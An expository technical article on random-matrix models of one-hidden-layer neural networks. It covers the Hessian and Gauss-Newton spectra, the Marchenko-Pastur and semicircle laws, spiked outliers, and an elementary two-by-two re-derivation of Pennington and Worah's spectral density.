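# Do random-matrix models of one-hidden-layer networks predict the gradient and Hessian spectra of trained networks?

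## The matrices being compared and the basic laws of random matrices

Random-matrix theory studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A histogram of all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix usually lies close to a fixed curve, which has a short formula in the classical cases. Researchers have used these formulas to model neural networks, in particular the matrices that describe the curvature of the training loss as a function of the parameters. The formulas assume that weights, data and errors are random in some specified way. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so whether the formulas still hold for trained networks is an open empirical question.

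The best worked-out cases are networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix $W_2$: $f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$. The vector $\theta$ contains all $P$ weights. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta)$, the average error over $N$ examples, usually by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

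### Why curvature eigenvalues matter for training

The Hessian $H$ is the $P \times P$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

On a quadratic loss, these eigenvalues determine how training proceeds at a given step size $\eta$. At distance $d$ from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the gradient is $\lambda d$, so one step changes $d$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)d$. For positive $\lambda$, the distance shrinks only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, which makes progress slow in directions with much smaller eigenvalues. For example, if the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the smallest is 0.01, the step size must be below 0.02. At $\eta = 0.01$, one step removes the error in the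 steepest direction, but halving the error in the flattest direction takes about 6,900 steps.

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian changes during training. In gradient descent on the full dataset, this eigenvalue rises and then hovers near $2/\eta$ (*Stochastic learning flow*, 2026). Gradient descent tends to drift into regions of higher curvature, and the finite step size pushes it back out. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, studied training with mini-batches, which are small random subsets of the data used at each step. They found that the average curvature of a mini-batch's loss along its own gradient settles at $2/\eta$, while the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian generally stays lower.

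The largest eigenvalue of a trained network depends partly on the step size and the batch size, but a theoretical formula whose only inputs are the distributions of weights, data and errors includes neither.

### Splitting the Hessian

For squared loss, $L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \|f(x_n) - y_n\|^2$, differentiating twice gives two terms:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top J_n}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_c r_{nc}\,\nabla^2 f_c(x_n)}_{R}$$

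Here $J_n$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the $C$ outputs at example $n$ with respect to the $P$ parameters, and $r_n = f(x_n) - y_n$ is the prediction error. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, because $v^\top G v$ is an average of squares for every vector $v$. The residual matrix $R$ can have eigenvalues of either sign.

A two-parameter case shows the division of labour. Take the network $f = aw$ with a single training target $y$, and set $a = w = 1$. Then

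$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}0&r\\r&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad r = 1-y.$$

With $y = 0$, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the residual matrix $R$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so all the negative curvature comes from $R$. With $y = 1$, the network fits its target, so $R$ is zero and the Hessian equals $G$.

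Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy instead. The network's outputs pass through the softmax function, which turns them into class probabilities $p_n$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig (2021), in *ViViT*, write the split for any convex loss, and for cross-entropy it becomes

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_np_n^\top\big)J_n,\qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_c (p_{nc} - \mathbb{1}[y_n = c])\,\nabla^2 f_c(x_n).$$

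(The split depends on where one cuts the calculation into "network" and "loss". The convention here, and the usual one, cuts just before the softmax.)

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between $H$ and $G$ in terms of the size of the errors, so the gap vanishes when the fit is perfect. With cross-entropy, however, $R$ and $G$ both shrink as the network grows confident, so $R$ need not become negligible *relative to* $G$. With two classes and probability $p$ on the right one, the errors in $R$ have size $1-p$, and the weight inside $G$ is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ these are 0.01 and 0.0099. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, calls it a misconception that the Hessian becomes the Gauss-Newton matrix once training error reaches zero.

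### The Fisher matrix and the gradient second-moment matrix

Two more matrices differ only in the labels they use. Both losses can be read as negative log-likelihoods, squared loss for a Gaussian with unit variance centred on the network's output and cross-entropy for a categorical distribution. The Fisher information matrix is the average over inputs of the expected outer product $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood and the label is drawn *from the model's own predictions*. The gradient second-moment matrix averages the same outer product with the *true* labels.

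For squared loss, the gradient at one example is $J_n^\top r_n$, up to sign, and its outer product is $J_n^\top r_n r_n^\top J_n$. If the label is drawn from the model, $r_n$ is unit-variance noise, so the expectation of $r_nr_n^\top$ is the identity and the Fisher matrix is exactly $G$. For cross-entropy, the expectation is $\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_np_n^\top$, and the Fisher matrix again equals $G$. The gradient second-moment matrix uses the true labels, so $r_nr_n^\top$ is not replaced by its expectation. In the two-parameter example with $y = 1$, this matrix is zero, while the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of 2.

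Papers use the names of these matrices inconsistently. Kunstner and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers tend to use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with true labels, whereas statisticians often use it for the Fisher matrix averaged over observed inputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that people often call the true-label version simply the Fisher, or even the Gauss-Newton matrix, although in general it equals neither. A spectrum published under one of these names may therefore belong to another matrix, so it is safer to check the formula.

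### Most Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are zero

Stacking the Jacobians of all $N$ examples gives a matrix $J$ with $NC$ rows and $P$ columns. For squared loss, $G = J^\top J/N$. The reversed product $JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, an $NC \times NC$ matrix that holds the inner products between output gradients at different examples.

Up to the factor $N$, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $J^\top J v = \lambda v$ with $v \neq 0$ and $\lambda \neq 0$, multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $JJ^\top(Jv) = \lambda (Jv)$. The vector $Jv$ cannot be zero, since then $\lambda v$ would be zero, so $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel. Swapping $J$ and $J^\top$ in this argument proves the converse. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda \neq 0$, then $J^\top u/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is a unit eigenvector of $J^\top J$.

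It follows that $G$ has at most $NC$ nonzero eigenvalues, the number of examples times the number of outputs. For a network with 1,000 parameters, 50 examples and 2 outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, but at least 900 of its eigenvalues are zero, and the other 100 are the eigenvalues of a 100-by-100 kernel. Under cross-entropy, adding the same constant to every output leaves the softmax unchanged, so each example contributes at most $C - 1$ directions, and at most 50 eigenvalues are nonzero in this example.

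This bound does not apply to the residual matrix, so the full Hessian may have far fewer exact zeros. The bound also depends on having finitely many examples. Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, average over the whole input distribution instead, so the number of examples does not force any zeros.

### Spectral density and the Stieltjes transform

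The spectral density of a $P \times P$ matrix places weight $1/P$ on each eigenvalue. For large matrices it often approaches a smooth curve, perhaps with a spike at zero. The continuous part, which contains nearly all the eigenvalues, is called the bulk, and an eigenvalue separated from it is called an outlier. Ten outliers among a million eigenvalues carry only $1/100{,}000$ of the weight, so they do not appear in the limiting density.

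Most derivations go through the Stieltjes transform, a function of a complex number $z$:

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_j \frac{1}{z-\lambda_j} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(z-M)^{-1}.$$

Just above the real line, at $z = \lambda + i\varepsilon$, each eigenvalue contributes a bump of width about $\varepsilon$ to the imaginary part of $g$. Dividing the imaginary part by $-\pi$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the density: $\rho(\lambda) = -\frac{1}{\pi}\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\mathrm{Im}\,g(\lambda+i\varepsilon)$. Working with $g$ is useful because it often satisfies a simple algebraic equation when the density does not. Expanding $g$ in powers of $1/z$ also gives the averages of $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$, $\lambda^3$ and so on, which is how Pennington and Worah compute their spectrum.

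### The semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws

Take a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are otherwise independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. This is a Wigner matrix. Deleting one row and column barely changes a large matrix, and that observation leads to the equation $g = 1/(z - \sigma^2 g)$. It is a quadratic in $g$. Solving it and taking the imaginary part gives the semicircle law,

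$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\sqrt{4\sigma^2-\lambda^2},\qquad -2\sigma\le\lambda\le2\sigma.$$

*Universality of Wigner random matrices* (2010) stresses that the curve does not depend on the details of the entries' distribution, so the entries need not be Gaussian. Under this law, half the eigenvalues are negative, so it cannot describe a Gauss-Newton matrix, but it is a natural first guess for the residual matrix.

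The natural guess for the Gauss-Newton matrix is a Wishart matrix, $S = XX^\top/n$, where $X$ has $p$ rows, $n$ columns and independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. It is the sample covariance of $n$ observations of $p$ unrelated variables. As both dimensions grow with $p/n \to c$, the spectral density approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law, given here in the form used by *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026):

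$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi c\,\sigma^2\lambda}\ \text{ on } [\lambda_-,\lambda_+],\qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1\pm\sqrt c)^2,$$

plus a point mass of $1 - 1/c$ at zero if $c > 1$. With 500 variables and 1,000 observations the eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.91, even though the true covariance is the identity and every true eigenvalue is 1. All of that spread is sampling noise.

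If the 100 rows of $J$ for the network with 1,000 parameters were independent noise of unit variance, $c$ would be 10. The law then predicts that 90% of the eigenvalues of $J^\top J/100$ are zero, in line with the rank bound, and that the other hundred lie between 4.7 and 17.3. Changing $\sigma^2$ rescales both ends of this range by the same factor, so for any $\sigma^2$ the model predicts an empty gap above zero and nonzero eigenvalues that differ from one another by a factor of at most about 3.7. Models that combine a Wishart matrix for $G$ with a Wigner matrix for $R$ need a rule for adding their spectra, known as free addition.

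### When a spike leaves the bulk

A spiked model adds a low-rank signal to a random matrix. In the rank-one case, the sum is $A + \theta vv^\top$, where $A$ is the random matrix and $v$ is a unit vector chosen independently of $A$. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the sum but not of $A$, then $v^\top(\lambda - A)^{-1}v = 1/\theta$. Because $v$ is independent of $A$, the left side is close to the average of $1/(\lambda-\lambda_j)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $A$, which is the Stieltjes transform $g(\lambda)$. An outlier therefore sits where $g(\lambda) = 1/\theta$, the condition that *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) states for general $A$. To the right of the bulk, $g$ decreases, so its largest value there is at the edge. If the spike is weak enough that $1/\theta$ exceeds this value, the equation has no solution and no outlier appears.

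For a Wigner matrix the spike must exceed $\sigma$, and the outlier then lands at $\theta + \sigma^2/\theta$. For a Wishart matrix with unit variance, suppose the true covariance has one eigenvalue $1+\beta$ and all others equal to 1. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that an outlier emerges above the bulk only if $\beta > \sqrt c$, and that it lands at

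$$(1+\beta)\left(1+\frac{c}{\beta}\right).$$

They checked this by simulation with 1,000 variables, 2,000 observations and two large true eigenvalues, 3 and 4. The formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. One Gaussian sample gave 3.78 and 4.59, and a sample with entries of ±1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. With only 100 variables and 200 observations, the lower outlier in the Gaussian sample was 3.55, so we should expect some disagreement at small sizes even when every assumption holds.

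An outlier's eigenvector points only partly along the signal. In the Wishart case, the squared cosine of the angle between them tends to $(1-c/\beta^2)/(1+c/\beta)$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, works through an example with $c = 0.5$. (Its printed formula has $c/\beta^2$ instead of $c/\beta$ in the denominator, apparently a misprint.) At $\beta = 1.5$, an outlier appears near 3.33, above the bulk edge at 2.91, but its eigenvector is about 40 degrees from the signal. At $\beta = 0.5$, below the threshold of 0.71, the eigenvalue histogram looks the same as it would for pure noise, even though the signal is present.

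### Four things a match can mean

When a paper reports that a random-matrix model matches a network's spectrum, the match may be in the shape of the bulk, the number and position of the outliers, the directions of the eigenvectors, or the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues. A match in one of these implies little about the others.

The bulk matches if the predicted density curve fits the measured one, including any mass at zero and the position of the edges. This is no evidence about outliers, which need a separate test, because Baik and Silverstein's spiked matrices have exactly the same limiting density as unspiked ones. A spiked model can pass that test easily if someone reads the spikes off the measured spectrum and puts them in by hand. The test is much harder if their number and size have to follow from the data and the architecture.

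Two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but entirely different eigenvectors, so matching eigenvalues doesn't show that the eigenvectors match. The Gaussian orthogonal ensemble consists of Wigner matrices with Gaussian entries whose variance is twice as large on the diagonal as off it. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, shows that the eigenvectors of such a matrix form a uniformly random set of perpendicular directions, independent of the eigenvalues. If a trained network's leading eigenvectors line up with identifiable features of the data, a model of this kind fails to describe that alignment, even if its eigenvalue density fits well.

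Spacing concerns the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues. In the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains the factor $\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|$, which goes to zero whenever two eigenvalues meet, so close pairs are rare. A diagonal matrix with entries drawn independently from the semicircle law also has a semicircle density, but its eigenvalues do not repel each other and often nearly coincide. Conversely, smoothly stretching the eigenvalues of a Gaussian orthogonal matrix destroys the semicircle but preserves the statistics of the gaps, measured relative to the local average. Wigner's original success in nuclear physics was at this local scale, where his model described the spacings between energy levels without getting the forces inside the nucleus right.

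## The exact Gauss-Newton spectrum of a random one-hidden-layer network

Pennington and Worah derived the limiting spectral density of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ for a one-hidden-layer network with random weights. Their derivation accounts for the dependence between entries of the network's Jacobian, which are products of weights, inputs and activations, with each weight entering many of them. Because of this dependence, the Marchenko-Pastur law for independent noise does not directly apply. Their formula has no fitted parameters and depends only on three numbers determined by the activation function $\phi$.

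### The assumptions

The network $f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$ has no biases, and its input, hidden layer and output all have width $n$. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/n$, and the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians. The network has squared loss on infinitely many training examples, and $n$ is then taken to infinity.

With these variances, the signal $h_a = \sum_b (W_1)_{ab}x_b$ into each hidden unit is close to a standard Gaussian. The activation must have zero mean and finite moments over such a signal, but it may have a kink. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(x,0)$, does not have zero mean, so Pennington and Worah subtract its mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

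A network of width $n$ has $P = 2n^2$ parameters, so a network of width 128 has 32,768 parameters and as many eigenvalues. Most real networks use finite data, activations with a nonzero mean, and far fewer outputs than hidden units, and all three change the spectrum.

### Three constants that describe the activation

Let $h$ be a standard Gaussian variable. The constants are

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[\phi(h)^2],\qquad \eta' = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)^2],\qquad \zeta = \big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)]\big)^2.$$

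Here $\eta$ is the paper's notation for the mean square of the activation, not the step size. $\eta'$ is the mean square of the activation's slope, and $\zeta$ is the square of its mean slope. For Gaussian $h$, integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(h)] = \mathbb{E}[h\phi(h)]$. The mean slope is therefore also the slope of the best straight-line fit to $\phi$, so $\zeta$ measures how much of the activation is linear.

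Expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution, makes the relation between the constants plain. Write $\phi(h) = c_1 h + c_2(h^2-1)/\sqrt2 + \dots$, with each polynomial scaled to unit variance. Then

$$\eta = \sum_k c_k^2,\qquad \eta' = \sum_k k\,c_k^2,\qquad \zeta = c_1^2.$$

It follows that $\zeta \le \eta \le \eta'$, with equality only for a linear activation. Rescaling $\phi$ multiplies all three constants by the same factor, so we can set $\eta = 1$. The shifted ReLU then has slope 1.713 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which gives $\eta' = 1.467$ and $\zeta = 0.733$.

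### The moment method

Pennington and Worah find the density from its moments, the averages $\frac1P\mathrm{tr}\,G^k$, which determine the Stieltjes transform $g(z)$.

The simplest example is the matrix $WW^\top$, where $W$ is $n\times n$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$. Its second moment is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(WW^\top)^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i,j,k,l}\mathbb{E}[W_{ij}W_{kj}W_{kl}W_{il}].$$

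A Gaussian average of four factors is a sum over the three ways of pairing them, and a pairing contributes only if the two factors in each pair are the same entry of $W$. Pairing the first factor with the second forces $i = k$. Three free indices remain, so this term contributes $\frac1n\cdot n^3\cdot\frac1{n^2} = 1$. Pairing the first with the fourth forces $j = l$ and also contributes 1. Pairing the first with the third forces both equalities and contributes only $1/n$. The second moment is therefore $2 + 1/n$. In higher moments too, the only pairings that survive at large $n$ are those whose connecting lines don't cross when the factors are placed around a circle. The Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, … count these pairings, and they are the moments of the Marchenko-Pastur law for a square matrix. That law has density $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{(4-x)/x}$ on $[0,4]$.

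A nonlinear activation complicates the count because $\phi(h_a)$ depends on a whole row of $W_1$. Pennington and Worah had already handled this in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017) for the matrix $YY^\top$ with $Y = \phi(WX)$, where $X$ is a matrix of random data. They split the calculation into counting a family of planar graphs and evaluating a Gaussian integral for each graph. The resulting spectrum depends on the activation only through $\eta$ and $\zeta$. To test this, they fitted linear regressions to the outputs of random hidden layers, using a new random activation for each simulation while keeping $\eta/\zeta$ at a chosen value. The training errors matched the predicted curves.

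Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, later obtained the same equation for $YY^\top$ by working directly with the Stieltjes transform instead of computing moments, which requires less combinatorics. The Gauss-Newton matrix is harder to analyze than $YY^\top$ because it has a block for each layer and a block that couples them. The constant $\eta'$ enters through the first-layer block, which contains derivatives of the activation.

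### The linear network

The case $\phi(x) = x$ needs no graph counting. Change the weights by small matrices $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The output changes by $(W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1)x$, and since the inputs have identity covariance, the mean squared change is

$$\|W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. This is the quadratic form of $G$, because $v^\top Gv$ is by definition the mean squared change in the outputs for a parameter change $v$.

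The nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ are those of the map $Z \mapsto W_2W_2^\top Z + ZW_1^\top W_1$ on $n\times n$ matrices, for the same reason that $J^\top J$ and $JJ^\top$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $W_2W_2^\top$ with eigenvalue $a$, and $q$ is an eigenvector of $W_1^\top W_1$ with eigenvalue $b$, then the map multiplies $Z = uq^\top$ by $a+b$. There are $n^2$ such pairs, and the other $n^2$ eigenvalues of $G$ are zero.

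*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) gives the same sum of two terms for inputs with any covariance matrix. The zero eigenvalues arise because replacing $W_1$ by $MW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2M^{-1}$ leaves a linear network's output unchanged for every invertible matrix $M$, and $M$ has $n^2$ free entries.

For random weights, $a$ and $b$ behave like independent draws from the Marchenko-Pastur law on $[0,4]$. Half the eigenvalues of $G$ are therefore zero, and the rest follow the distribution of $a+b$, which reaches 8. Pennington and Worah give the density in closed form:

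$$\rho(\lambda) = \tfrac12\delta(\lambda) + \frac{1}{2\pi^2}E(k) + \frac{4-\lambda}{8\pi^2}K(k),\qquad k = \frac{\lambda(8-\lambda)}{16},\quad 0\le\lambda\le8.$$

Here $\delta(\lambda)$ is a point mass at zero, $K(k) = \int_0^{\pi/2}d\theta/\sqrt{1-k\sin^2\theta}$, and $E(k)$ is the same integral with the square root in the numerator. The continuous part starts at $1/2\pi \approx 0.16$ just above $\lambda = 0$, falls to about 0.05 at $\lambda = 4$, and vanishes at $\lambda = 8$. It has no gap above zero, unlike the Marchenko-Pastur spectrum for a Jacobian of pure noise with more parameters than rows.

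### The theorem and a simpler form of it

For a general activation, Pennington and Worah's theorem expresses the Stieltjes transform as a double integral:

$$g(z) = \iint \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2-2z}{2\zeta^2 D}\,d\mu_1(\lambda_1)\,d\mu_2(\lambda_2),$$

$$D = (\eta-\zeta)(\eta'-\zeta)+\lambda_1(z-\eta+\zeta)+\lambda_2(z-\eta'+\zeta)-z^2.$$

The measure $d\mu_1$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{(\eta'+3\zeta-\lambda_1)/(\lambda_1-\eta'+\zeta)}\,d\lambda_1$, and $d\mu_2$ is the same with $\eta$ in place of $\eta'$. This form makes it hard to see where the eigenvalues lie or why. A reviewer of Pennington and Worah's paper also complained that the proof omitted many details and relied on lemmas from the 2017 paper. A more elementary argument gives the same formula and explains its shape.

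Split the activation and its slope into their linear parts and remainders:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt\zeta\,h + \psi(h),\qquad \phi'(h) = \sqrt\zeta + \chi(h).$$

(If the mean slope is negative, flip the sign of $\phi$, which does not affect the spectrum.) The remainders have mean squares $\eta-\zeta$ and $\eta'-\zeta$. After a small change of the weights, the output changes by

$$\sqrt\zeta\,(W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1)x \;+\; W_2\big(\chi(h)\odot\Delta_1x\big) \;+\; \Delta_2\psi(h),$$

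where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The first term is the linear network's response, scaled by $\sqrt\zeta$.

In a wide network, the rows of $W_1$ are nearly perpendicular, so the remainders at different hidden units are nearly uncorrelated with each other and with the linear term. They act like independent noise, and their contributions to the mean squared change simply add:

$$v^\top Gv \approx \zeta\,\|W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1\|^2 + (\eta'-\zeta)\|\Delta_1\|^2 + (\eta-\zeta)\|\Delta_2\|^2.$$

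The squared entries of the neglected part of $G$ sum to order $n$. This is too little, spread over $2n^2$ eigenvalues, to change the limiting density, but it can move a few eigenvalues a long way.

To find the eigenvalues of the approximate form, choose a singular value $\sqrt a$ of $W_2$ with left and right singular vectors $u$ and $v$, and a singular value $\sqrt b$ of $W_1$ with singular vectors $p$ and $q$. Set $\Delta_1 = s\,vq^\top$ and $\Delta_2 = t\,up^\top$. The quadratic form becomes $\zeta(s\sqrt a+t\sqrt b)^2 + (\eta'-\zeta)s^2+(\eta-\zeta)t^2$, and different choices of singular values do not mix. The approximate matrix therefore falls apart into $n^2$ blocks of size two:

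$$M(a,b) = \begin{pmatrix}\eta'-\zeta+\zeta a & \zeta\sqrt{ab}\\ \zeta\sqrt{ab} & \eta-\zeta+\zeta b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The limiting spectrum of $G$ is the pooled distribution of both eigenvalues of $M(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the Marchenko-Pastur law on $[0,4]$.

This agrees exactly with the theorem. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the two diagonal entries. The Stieltjes transform of one block is half the trace of $(z-M)^{-1}$, which is $(2z-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/2$ divided by the determinant of $z-M$. That determinant is

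$$(z-\lambda_1)(z-\lambda_2)-(\lambda_1-\eta'+\zeta)(\lambda_2-\eta+\zeta) = -D,$$

so the ratio is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2-2z)/2D$. Changing variables from $\lambda_1$ to $a$ turns $d\mu_1$ into $\zeta$ times the Marchenko-Pastur law, and likewise for $d\mu_2$ and $b$. The two factors of $\zeta$ cancel the $\zeta^2$ in the denominator.

For the error function scaled to $\eta = 1$, the other constants are $\eta' = 1.226$ and $\zeta = 0.914$. With $a = b = 1$, the eigenvalues of the block are 2.03 and 0.19. A linear network would have 2 and 0, so the nonlinearity barely changes the larger eigenvalue but makes the smaller one nonzero.

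Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, found the same structure in the neural tangent kernel of a network with a single output, in a limit where the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. If the activation is quadratic, the output weights all have size one, and the input and hidden layers are equally wide, then half the eigenvalues of the underlying covariance matrix are zero. The other half are distributed like the sum of two independent draws from a Marchenko-Pastur law. Here too, the structure comes from the singular values of a weight matrix, and a more general activation adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Benigni and Paquette remark that in virtually every model of this kind the nonlinearity acts as "linear + noise" for the overall eigenvalue distribution.

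### Where the eigenvalues lie

The block $M(a,b)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\eta'-\zeta$ and $\eta-\zeta$, plus $\zeta$ times the outer product of the vector $(\sqrt a,\sqrt b)$ with itself. Adding a positive rank-one matrix to a two-by-two diagonal matrix puts one eigenvalue between the two diagonal entries and the other above both. So half of the eigenvalues of $G$ lie between $\eta-\zeta$ and $\eta'-\zeta$, and the other half lie above $\eta'-\zeta$. In a linear network both boundaries are zero, so every eigenvalue in the lower half is zero.

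The top of the spectrum comes from $a = b = 4$:

$$\lambda_+ = \tfrac12\Big(\eta+\eta'+6\zeta+\sqrt{(\eta'-\eta)^2+64\zeta^2}\Big).$$

The table gives these positions for four activations, all scaled to $\eta = 1$. The last column measures how unequal the eigenvalues are, and the optimal quadratic is the activation that minimises it.

| Activation | $\eta'$ | $\zeta$ | Lower edge $\eta-\zeta$ | Boundary between halves $\eta'-\zeta$ | Upper edge $\lambda_+$ | $m_2/m_1^2$ |
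|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Error function | 1.226 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.467 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| Optimal quadratic | 1.923 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 1.846 | 2.25 | 1.105 |

The lower half never extends beyond $\eta+3\zeta$, the value reached at $a = 0$, $b = 4$. If $\eta'-\eta > 4\zeta$, that point lies below $\eta'-\zeta$ and the spectrum splits in two. The optimal quadratic has such a gap, from 1.231 to 1.846. Pennington and Worah list two more special points, where the density has a kink. These also come from corners of the square of possible values for $a$ and $b$. One is the upper eigenvalue at $a = 4$, $b = 0$, and the other is the lower eigenvalue at $a = b = 4$.

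For nonlinear activations, the paper also reports delta peaks at $\eta-\zeta$ and $\eta'-\zeta$, meaning that a positive fraction of the eigenvalues equals each of these values. The two-by-two form does not support these peaks when $\zeta > 0$. An eigenvalue equals $\eta-\zeta$ only if $b = 0$, and it equals $\eta'-\zeta$ only if $a = 0$. Both events have probability zero because the Marchenko-Pastur law for a square matrix has no point mass.

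The law's density grows like $1/\sqrt x$ near zero, so the density of $G$ grows the same way near both points. It goes to infinity there, but the area under it stays finite. For the error function, about 0.7% of the eigenvalues lie within 0.0001 of the lower edge, and about 0.07% lie within 0.000001. If there were a true delta peak at that edge, the share would stop shrinking as the window narrowed.

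Point masses are easy to confuse with other features of the spectrum on a histogram. True point masses appear when $\zeta = 0$, which holds for every even activation. In that case $M(a,b)$ is diagonal and does not depend on $a$ or $b$. For the shifted absolute value, half the eigenvalues are at 1 and half are at 2.75 in the limit.

### The upper edge need not be the largest eigenvalue

Pennington and Worah identify $\lambda_+$ with the maximum eigenvalue of $G$. A limiting density cannot establish this, because a vanishing fraction of outliers does not affect the density. This identification is false for the optimal quadratic.

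If we change the incoming weights of each hidden unit $a$ by $c_a$ times their current values, for a fixed vector $c$, the output changes by $W_2$ applied to the vector with entries $c_a\phi'(h_a)h_a$. Averaged over inputs, this change is $\mathbb{E}[h\phi'(h)]\,W_2c$, a shift in the mean output common to all inputs. If $c$ points along the leading singular direction of $W_2$, then $\|W_2c\|^2$ is close to $4\|c\|^2$. The parameter change has norm close to $\|c\|$, so the curvature in this direction is at least $4\,\mathbb{E}[h\phi'(h)]^2$.

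For the optimal quadratic, this comes to 7.4, more than three times the upper edge of 2.25. At most order $n$ of the $2n^2$ eigenvalues can lie outside the bulk in this way, so the density is still correct. However, the maximum step size for gradient descent is 0.27 or less, compared with the $2/2.25 \approx 0.89$ calculated from the edge. For odd activations such as the linear function and the error function, $\mathbb{E}[h\phi'(h)]$ is zero and this mechanism produces no outliers.

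### Does nonlinearity improve the conditioning?

As a measure of how unequal the eigenvalues are, Pennington and Worah use the ratio $m_2/m_1^2$, where $m_1$ is the mean eigenvalue and $m_2$ is the mean squared eigenvalue. It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues coincide, and it does not depend on the overall scale. The two-by-two form gives both moments quickly. The Marchenko-Pastur law on $[0,4]$ has mean 1 and second moment 2, so averaging half the trace of $M$ and of $M^2$ yields

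$$m_1 = \tfrac12(\eta+\eta'),\qquad m_2 = \tfrac12(\eta^2+\eta'^2+4\zeta^2).$$

The linear network has the highest ratio of any activation, 3. The best possible activation follows from the Hermite expansion. Set $\eta = 1$ and fix $\zeta = c_1^2$. The remaining weight $1-\zeta$ should go to the quadratic term, because higher terms raise $\eta'$ and make the two layers' curvatures more unequal. Then $\eta' = 2-\zeta$, and the ratio is

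$$\frac{m_2}{m_1^2} = \frac{2(5-4\zeta+5\zeta^2)}{(3-\zeta)^2}.$$

This is smallest at $\zeta = 1/13$, where it equals $21/19 \approx 1.105$. The corresponding activation is $\phi(x) = \big(x+\sqrt6(x^2-1)\big)/\sqrt{13}$. Pennington and Worah warn that it grows quickly for large inputs and may be too unstable for actual networks.

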